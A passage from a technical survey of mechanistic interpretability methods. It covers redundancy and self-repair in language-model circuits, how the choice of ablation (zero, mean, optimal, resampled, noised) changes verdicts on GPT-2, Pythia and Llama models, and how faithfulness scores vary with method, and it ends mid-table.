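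The second corollary follows from the definitions of faithfulness and completeness. A faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, because one working sender keeps the gate active. A complete circuit needs every edge of an OR gate, because the gate stays active until all its senders are removed, but it needs only one edge from each AND gate, because cutting that edge turns the gate off. Most searches use noising, so they tend to return circuits that reproduce the behaviour but leave out enough of the model that the rest can still produce it.

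Chen and colleagues propose running each search in both directions. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND edges, those that appear only in the denoising circuit as OR edges, and those in both as ADDER edges. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. As predicted, removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing a second ADDER edge added substantially to the damage.

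They then compared the circuits on IOI and two other tasks, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Circuits from the combined method were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and denoising alone did worse. With EAP, however, the combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising ones, as one would expect if noising had missed every OR edge. The combined circuits were also more complete, since removing one damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. Repeated searches also produced more consistent circuits with the combined method. On IOI at 5,000 edges, two noising circuits differed by an average of 127 more edges than two combined circuits when the search used ACDC, and by about 510 more when it used Edge Pruning.

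The proportions of the gates are less informative about the model. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas EAP and Edge Pruning returned far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also returned few AND edges. Because the counts vary this much with the algorithm, they can't be used to measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. The labels also depend on the assumption that the noising and denoising circuits are the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER edges appear only there and are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues show that matching the sizes keeps this error acceptably low, but two searches could return the same number of edges and still differ in strictness.

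In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For instance, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token heads and heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. We would expect this if the OR edges reflect real redundancy.

### Self-repair

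In language models, redundancy often becomes visible only after an intervention, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR gate. Backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two quantities for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when a researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and lets the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would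 expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement should also harm later layers that use the output.

To find out why, they recorded every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, which they call the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

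The 70% includes both what backup components supply and the weaker push from the MLPs, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs' weaker push. The two mechanisms have different implications for necessity. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's score and the only other component that matters is one that compensates for it.

- If a backup supplies 0.7 whenever the head fails, the clean output is 1 and noising the head lowers it to 0.7. Denoising the head raises the corrupted output from 0 to 1. The head has *N* = 0.3 and *R* = 1, as in a partial OR.
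- If an "eraser" always subtracts 70% of whatever the head writes, the clean output is only 0.3 and noising the head lowers it to 0. The head has *N* = 1 and *R* = 1, because nothing can replace it.

Removing the head has a total effect of 0.3 in both cases even though its direct effect is 1, so comparing direct and total effects gives 70% compensation for each. But only the first head is redundant. Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the backup heads they tested in GPT-2 small already opposed the signal before any ablation, which suggests that some apparent backups are partly erasers.

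Wang and colleagues had speculated that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### Later measurements of self-repair

A year later, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurement from whole layers on factual prompts to single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but later components rarely restored the full effect, and the amount varied too much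 to be described by a fixed percentage. For a single head, self-repair could be nearly absent on one token and exceed the original effect on another, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, in a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With *S* and *S*′ for the factor before and after the ablation, and ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, the change for a head with no later components to respond is

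Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the LayerNorm scaling factor from *S* to *S*′, with *S*/*S*′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. More than a third of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat the number as a rough indication because the underlying ratios are often extreme.

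They traced another part to a small number of neurons that act as erasers. When they ablated a head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A researcher who wanted to disable the repair would therefore have to find the responsible neurons again for each kind of prompt.

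The backup name movers turned out to be less specialised than their name implies. On more general text, they move names even without ablation. They also do so on the IOI task if given the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it writes a signal that it is done, so the later ones do not do it. They call this account speculative and note, as evidence against it, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have replacements.

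Partial self-repair is often tolerable when the goal is to find a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when self-repair hides much of their effect, and errors are more likely for borderline components. Self-repair is a more serious problem for the claim that a component is unnecessary, because a low *N* could mean either that the component does nothing or that another component compensates for its loss.

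### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have two terms for these situations. An effect is overdetermined if several causes are active at once and each would have been enough. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a second would have produced it if the first had failed. Both are a problem for the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which describes a programming language for modelling causes, gives an example in which one neuron makes another fire, but the second still fires if the first is switched off, because a backup neuron triggers it.

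*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the distinction to neural networks. A layer with thousands of neurons has thousands of simultaneous causes, some of which are bound to have similar effects, so overdetermination should be common. This may be why engineers can prune large parts of a trained network with little loss in performance. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that overdetermination and preemption affect any method that intervenes on one cause among many.

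Denoising finds both members of an OR in cases of overdetermination, where both components are active in the clean run and a researcher can copy either activation into the corrupted run. In cases of preemption, it misses a backup that is inactive in the clean run. Copying the backup's inactive state into the corrupted run restores nothing, so *R* = 0. Noising the backup also changes nothing, because the main component is still working, so *N* = 0. Running both directions, as Chen and colleagues recommend, would therefore not find the backup. Their proofs assume that every sender is active in the clean run.

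A researcher can detect a backup of this kind by removing the main component first. A silent backup head has *N* = 0 while the name movers are intact, but knocking it out after they are removed lowers the logit difference. So whether the head is "necessary" depends on what else the researcher has already changed.

### Negative components

Components that lower performance, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete, because leaving out a negative component can cancel the error from leaving out a positive one.

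In a simple example, a behaviour depends on four components whose contributions add up. Three contribute +2 each and one contributes −2, for a total of 4. A researcher proposes a circuit made up of two of the positive components. This circuit alone scores 4, the same as the full model, so it looks perfectly faithful. Removing it leaves +2 and −2, which sum to 0, so it also looks perfectly complete. Yet it contains only half of the components involved. Adding the missing positive component would raise the circuit's score to 6, which looks like a worse match.

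The circuit falsely passes the completeness test because, when contributions add, a circuit that accounts for 100% of the score leaves 0% for everything else, even if the remainder contains parts that cancel each other. Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem. A measure that penalises any departure from the original output can help, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Reporting positive and negative contributions separately would also expose the cancellation in the example.

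Negative components also contribute to self-repair. When a researcher ablates heads that promote a name, heads that suppress it have less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that partly explains backup behaviour this way. The loss after knocking out the name movers in GPT-2 small may therefore be small both because other components start to promote "Mary" and because negative heads suppress it less.

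### Many circuits for one behaviour

If many edges can stand in for one another, a search should return a different circuit each time. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this at a larger scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their models read five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, then had to predict the target. Only the frequency of the words in the training data varied. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent samples for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, which produced 75 circuits.

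The circuits showed some signs of specialisation, but the differences in overlap were small. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, and in most models the circuits for rare words were larger. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the edges that either contained, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Only 21–27% of that model's edges appeared in all three searches on the same band.

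These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. A circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the core of edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. The average gain on the other bands was 81% of the gain on the edges' own band in the smallest model and 97% in the largest, whereas edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Swapping internal states between bands led to the same conclusion. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, whichever band it came from.

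In the largest model, though, circuits found on frequent words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% on frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports that explanation, since its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the frequent-word circuits mostly transferred better. The team also trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism. The experiments did not test for specialisation within a component or at particular word positions, so the model could still treat rare words differently at that level.

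By the usual standards, nearly all of these circuits would count as both sufficient and necessary. In the four larger models, each circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. Two circuits that share little more than a third of their edges can both pass because they share an important core. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy. Removing either circuit removes much of that core, so the test doesn't show whether the other edges were needed. The circuit is necessary as a set, but it doesn't follow that each edge is necessary or that no other circuit would work.

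ACDC uses noising and keeps an arbitrary edge at each OR gate, which plausibly explains the variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly suggest that small differences between inputs determine which of several interchangeable routes survives. They did not test this directly by running the searches with denoising. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

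### Which connections the evaluation keeps

Researchers usually evaluate circuits in a way that hides much of this variation. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components and the search selects one of those ten edges. An edge-level evaluation keeps that edge clean and corrupts the other nine, while a source-level evaluation keeps all ten clean because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most published studies evaluate whole components, which gives the circuit many connections that the search didn't select.

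They measured the difference on the core of edges common to all five conditions. Preserving only those edges gave an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. Preserving every outgoing connection from the same components gave 0.51 to 0.99. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Complete circuits had less accuracy left to gain than this common core. Preserving every outgoing connection would have made the largest model's core look like a nearly faithful circuit, even though its own edges could support only about one correct answer in eight.

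Either evaluation can be legitimate if the claim matches it. A source-level result supports the claim that a set of heads and MLPs is sufficient with all their outputs intact, but not a claim about which components pass information to which.

Testing edges and testing whole components can also lead to different conclusions about redundancy. Chen and colleagues found that the three name movers feed the final output through ADDER edges, which suggests that removing each one should lower the logit difference further, yet knocking out all three heads barely lowered it. This is probably because cutting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves the backup heads' input from that name mover unchanged, so they don't compensate. Knocking out the whole head changes that input and causes them to compensate.

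### Testing components together

One way to address these problems is to intervene on several components at once. If A and B form an OR, then *N*(A) = *N*(B) = 0, but noising both gives *N* = 1. Noising a main component together with its silent backup also reveals the backup, because the main component no longer masks the effect of noising it. In principle, testing every combination would reveal all the redundancy in a model.

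There are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> groups of any size. Testing only single heads and pairs would not have been enough for the IOI task, where three name movers work in parallel and have several backups. Testing combinations of edges takes even more runs. The graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges, or about 3.2 billion pairs, and each pair needs runs on many prompts. Their whole set of extractions, with ACDC testing one edge at a time, already took about 736 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues reject exhaustive testing for this reason and propose their two-way search instead, since it adds only a second pass.

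Joint tests remain practical when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. After ablating the three name movers, a researcher can test each of the other 141 heads to see which have become important. This finds replacements only for components the researcher already knew about, and other heads might take over if the first backups were also removed. Each additional ablation also moves the model further from any state it reaches on ordinary text, so a collapse after twenty simultaneous ablations is weaker evidence of shared responsibility than a collapse after two.

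## How the replacement activation changes the verdict

A model's performance can drop after an ablation for reasons that have little to do with what the component normally does. Every ablation replaces the component's activation with another value, which the later layers then use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can do damage. In deletion, the later layers lose the information that the original value carried about the input. In spoofing, the new value makes them process the input as if it were a different one, or conflicts with information elsewhere in the network. The measured drop combines both effects, and only the part caused by deletion shows that the behaviour needs the component.

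In an invented example, a head writes the value 5 when the answer is "Mary" and 3 when it is "John". The logit difference is 3 × (value − 4), so it is +3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. Replacing the value with the average, 4, removes the information and lowers the clean run's logit difference to 0 (*N* = 0.5). Replacing it with 0 lowers the logit difference to −12 (*N* = 2.5), a preference for "John" four times as strong as any real sentence produces. Of that 15-point drop, 3 points come from lost information and 12 from disruption.

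The common replacements differ in both respects.

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves | Distance from natural states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including parts that never vary | Nothing of the component's output | Often large, since the component may never output zero |
| Dataset mean | Whatever varies across the reference inputs | Whatever those inputs share | Usually smaller, though no real input need produce the average |
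| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Some or all of the noised words' identity, depending on the noise level | The other words, and possibly traces of the noised ones | Large, since no real word has such an embedding |
| Activation from a matched prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Everything the two prompts share | The value itself is natural, but its combination with the rest of the run may not be |
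| Optimal constant | Whatever varies with the input | Whatever constant signal helps most | The least disruptive constant for the output, though the value itself may be unnatural |

### Zero and the mean

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference inputs and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example above, zero ablation removes both the constant 4 and the ±1 that distinguishes the two names. The paper therefore treats a large drop after zero ablation only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal".

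Whether the constant part of a component's output counts as part of its function depends on the claim. A head that always signals "a name comes next" contributes to the right answer on every IOI sentence, but it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Mean ablation over IOI sentences keeps this signal, while zero ablation removes it.

The mean also depends on the reference inputs. If "Mary" is the correct answer for nine in ten of them, the mean in the example is 4.8 and the ablated model's output still favors "Mary" by 2.4. *N* is then only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the same head with a balanced set. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with unrelated names.

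### Values from other inputs

Resampling replaces a component's activation with one it produced on another input. If a researcher draws that input at random, the replacement carries no information about the current sentence, but it does carry information about the other one, which later layers may use. In the example, a value from a "John" sentence lowers the logit difference to −3, while the average lowers it only to 0. The larger drop doesn't mean that the head held more information.

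A matched prompt differs from the clean one only in chosen words, so the replacement activation still reflects everything else about the sentence. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, because the new value depends on the input. They call an ablation total if the new value does not depend on the input, as with zero, the mean or a random resample. If *N* is low under a partial ablation, the behaviour may still need the component for something that both prompts share.

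Matched prompts are also hard to construct outside simple tasks. Li and Janson note that each new task needs its own rule for building the pairs, and that some tasks may have no suitable pairs.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose the constant that does the least harm. Let *M*(*X*) be the model's output on input *X*, and *M*<sub>A</sub>(*X*, *a*) its output when component A has the value *a*. The optimal constant is

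*a*\* = arg min<sub>*a*</sub> E[*L*(*M*<sub>A</sub>(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *L* measures how far the altered output is from the original, and E is the average over task inputs. No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. A random replacement that is independent of the input can't do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Optimal ablation therefore gives the smallest loss of any total ablation.

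Since zero, the mean and *a*\* all carry no information about the individual input, Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of *a*\* to spoofing. They measured the losses for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was

- 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation,
- 17.7% of the loss under random resampling,
- 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, and
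- 88.9% of the loss under a matched prompt with different names.

By this measure, disruption accounts for nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect, but that figure depends on counting the loss of a constant signal as disruption. The head that always signals "a name comes next" would score zero under optimal ablation, even if the model did badly without that signal. Optimal ablation is therefore a good measure of how much a component contributes by responding to the input, but it does not reliably show whether the model could do without the component altogether.

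The choice of replacement activation also affects how good a circuit looks. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, Li and Janson found that replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using matched prompts, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using random resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand also compared better with other circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that disruption from outside the manual circuit had made it look worse than it was.

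Li and Janson also used optimal constants in place of noise for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. With these constants, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest value with Gaussian noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15–23, the average was 1.7% with optimal constants and 7.0% with noise. The high peak is partly a product of the method, because they trained a separate constant for each restored part to make restoring that part work as well as possible. This could only have raised the values for layers 15–23, so the near-zero results there are stronger evidence than the peak that noise makes layers that do little appear to have small effects.

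### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran what they believed was the first systematic study of these choices. They compared two ways of corrupting a run. One added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, scaled to three times the embeddings' standard deviation. The other replaced the key words with similar ones, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". They tested only denoising, so their results concern *R* and don't show whether *N* would change as much.

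The clean activations of five adjacent MLP layers at a time were restored at the last token of the subject, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the effect of restoring these activations in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with Meng and colleagues' claim that MLPs in the early-middle layers recall facts. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with token replacement.

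Token replacement sometimes gives sharper results than noise. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a peak up to 4 times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Noise and token replacement may give different results on factual recall partly because they test for different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so if a component represents only that fact, replacing one name with the other leaves nothing to restore. Noise can remove that information too, and restoring it may then raise the probability of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and these curves alone can't show whether the results differ because noise removes more information or because it disrupts the model.

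The IOI experiments give better evidence of disruption. On 500 sentences, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Using the probability of the correct name as the metric, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads with token replacement. With noise, they detected no name movers and only two S-inhibition heads, but they did detect one of the two main duplicate-token heads, which they had not detected with token replacement.

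Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although this duplicate-token head helps on clean sentences. Zhang and Nanda found that the head mostly stopped attending to the first "John" under noise. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly, so the noise probably broke its normal function. It would be wrong to call it a negative component when GPT-2 small processes real sentences.

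The name movers, which are downstream, showed the same problem. On clean sentences, their attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names, because the corrupted text was still an ordinary IOI sentence. Under noise, the name movers split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

Zhang and Nanda then restored all the S-inhibition heads together. This recovered 104% of the gap in logit difference under token replacement and 49% under noise. The heads therefore look fully sufficient in one experiment and half sufficient in the other, even though both experiments patched in the same clean activations. The likely reason is that noise also disturbed other signals to the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads could not repair. The attention patterns support this explanation, though Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

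Another test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. With probability as the metric, token replacement identified three helpful heads, all of which earlier studies of the task had also found. Noise identified seven, including only two of those three.

The noise level also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the correct answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore. Like Zhang and Nanda, they prefer replacing words to adding noise where suitable pairs exist.

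### What a corrupted prompt can reveal

With token replacement, the researcher still has to choose which words to change. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the running example, "John and Mary … John", and the information each one traces.

| Corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice and Bob … Alice" | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
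| "John and Mary … Mary" | Which name is repeated | The indirect object's name and position |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The two names change places throughout, so the answer is still the second name | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| "John and Mary … Alice" | No name is repeated | Features specific to the task, such as whether a name is repeated |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | All the names and the repetition | All components relevant to the task |

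Patching measures only the effect of what differs between the two sentences, so it can miss a component that the behaviour depends on. Suppose a head signals only that the first name is the repeated one. Its output would be the same on the clean sentence and on "Mary and John … Mary", so both its scores would be zero, even though the name movers depend on the signal in both sentences. The head could have a large effect if the corrupted sentence were "John and Mary … Mary" instead.

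Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what individual components track. Even the broadest corruption in the table leaves the type of answer unchanged, since every version should be completed with a name.

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which word to corrupt changed which heads they detected. When they corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and measure missed at least two of the three name movers. They then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either with noise or by substituting unrelated names, and five of the six combinations found all three. However, the S-inhibition heads, which had been among the clearest results before, no longer showed up.

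The circuit's structure explains why the verdict changes. With new names, the corrupted sentence reads something like "Alice and Bob … John", which doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring the S-inhibition heads can direct the name movers towards the second name, but that name is now "Bob". Restoring a name mover's output supplies "Mary" directly. The circuit needs both the S-inhibition signal and the name, an AND structure, and denoising finds only the component at the end of that structure. When the researchers replaced only the second "John", both original names were still present, so redirecting the name movers was enough.

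Both lists of heads are correct, but it would be a mistake to report either as the complete set that matters for the task. One experiment locates the heads that determine which name to copy, and the other locates the heads that carry the name itself.

### Faithfulness scores that move with the method

The same choices affect the faithfulness scores of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. They also retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

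- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With edges at specific word positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing means with activations from individual sentences lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for whole components but not for edges.
- Ablating at every position, and not just outside the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it consistently.
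- Using more sentences to compute the mean raised it.

The score also varied between prompts. It was higher when the sentence introduced the names in one order than in the other, and for a few sentences it reached tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% therefore doesn't mean the circuit recovers about 87% on a typical sentence. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits.

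Some of these discrepancies are measurement errors. A mean based on a few sentences still reflects the particular names in them, so a larger reference set gives a better estimate. A test can also fail to match the hypothesis, as when Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested whole components. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the connections in that case, and testing individual positions if the circuit specifies them.

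With that correction, the test that best fits the original hypothesis gives the IOI circuit a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit typically favors the right answer by a larger margin than the full model does. This may be because the circuit omits components that lower the right answer's score. The circuit therefore does not reproduce the model accurately, which was not apparent from the original score of 87%.

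Zero ablation and resampling can give opposite verdicts on the same edge, as Miller and colleagues demonstrate on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only to carry the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling the edge from another string changes nothing that the model uses, but setting it to zero destroys the position information and the program fails.

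The edge is therefore necessary for computing the proportion, but it does not distinguish one string from another. These answers are compatible, and the researcher has to decide whether tracking position counts as part of the task. Similarly, Miller and colleagues advise zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". However, zero ablation also disrupts later layers, so the resulting circuit may include components that play no part in making the model output a name.

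An earlier benchmark mixed the two ablation methods. It counted this edge as part of the true circuit because the edge was necessary under zero ablation, then penalized search algorithms for missing it even though they used resampling. When Miller and colleagues had all three algorithms ablate edges and compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

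### Results on newer models

Recent checks on larger models have found less disagreement, at least between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. On arithmetic, the figures were 60.2% and 55.4%. These differences are smaller than the variation between random samples of the data. Removing five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by only about 6%.

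Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean ablation more broadly, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ablated circuits made up of whole heads and MLPs, replacing the activations once with zeros and once with their mean over each task's corrupted inputs. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Li and Subramani also computed a necessity score from how much more damage ablating the circuit did than ablating a random set of equal size and similar make-up. For one of their two search methods, the score averaged 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means.

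The random control helps because it subtracts some of the damage that any large ablation would do. The agreement between the two replacements may still come partly from the circuits themselves. Under the same search method, ablating one task's circuit lowered accuracy on a second task almost as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Both replacements may have disabled components that all six tasks share, which would give similar results whether the damage came from lost information or from disruption.

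Results with zeros and means agreed less closely in some neuron-level circuits. For circuits from the other search method, the average necessity score fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means in one Llama-3.2-3B model, and from 0.48 to 0.39 in another version of the model. Li and Subramani reach the same overall conclusions with either replacement, but with a fixed threshold of 0.4, the verdict in both cases would depend on the replacement.

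Tests that keep only the circuit look less stable than tests that remove it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to languages with little training data, used mean ablation for its main results and then repeated the tests with zero ablation. Removing the circuit's heads still did the most damage on average, but the scores from keeping only the selected heads varied more. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a comparison set of heads scored well when kept alone, even though removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing everything else may have removed heads that interfered with the task.

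A keep-only test probably depends more on the replacement than the Llama-3.1-8B experiment did, because it ablates most of the model's heads at once, while that experiment ablated five. The newer results support using either zero or mean ablation to find a few very important components, but they do not show that the two are interchangeable for testing a circuit's sufficiency. None of the three papers repeats Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with token replacement, so it is still unknown whether the results of that comparison apply to larger models.

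### When an unnatural state gives the right answer

The general objection to these experiments is that they put the network in states it never reaches by itself. Matched prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that copying parts of natural activations can produce unnatural ones. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and all its natural values lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the origin. The proof extends to nearly every shape the natural values could form, with the exception of a box aligned with the axes.

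A replacement activation outside the natural range may do no harm. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't affect it. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about replacements that activate a pathway the model doesn't use on real inputs. If an unnatural replacement disrupts the model during an ablation, the ablated component looks more necessary than it is. Patching can make a component look sufficient by activating an unused pathway that produces the expected answer.

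Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. The interventions tried to change the answer by inserting information from another prompt or pushing activations along a direction, so the results apply more to sufficiency claims than to plain ablation.

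A small distance between the edited activation and natural ones at the patched component does not show that the experiment used the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen tested two distance measures on a task about choosing "he" or "she". They scored each measure by how often it ranked an edit that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more unnatural than one that succeeded through the normal mechanism. Guessing would give 0.5, but the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations.

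Liu and Chen used a better check, which forces neurons in later layers back into the ranges they have on natural inputs and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some cases, but none of the checks was reliable in every case.

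In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, although the check can miss unnatural combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen used a method that learns which direction to swap between two prompts, and barred it from the directions that carry the genuine signal. About 30% of the cases where it still changed the verb relied on out-of-range activity. The risk of a false sufficiency claim therefore seems greatest when researchers train an intervention to produce the answer they are looking for.

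## How the output measure changes the verdict

A patching run produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the researcher has to reduce these scores to a single number, *m*, before calculating *N* or *R*. The usual choices for *m* are logit difference, log-probability, probability, KL divergence and accuracy. Choosing a different measure can reverse the verdict on the same run.

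### The five measures

In the measures below, *z*(*t*) is the logit of token *t* and *p*(*t*) is its probability. The measures are for the IOI sentence, where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong.

| Measure | Formula | What leaves it unchanged | Where it flattens out |
|---|---|---|---|
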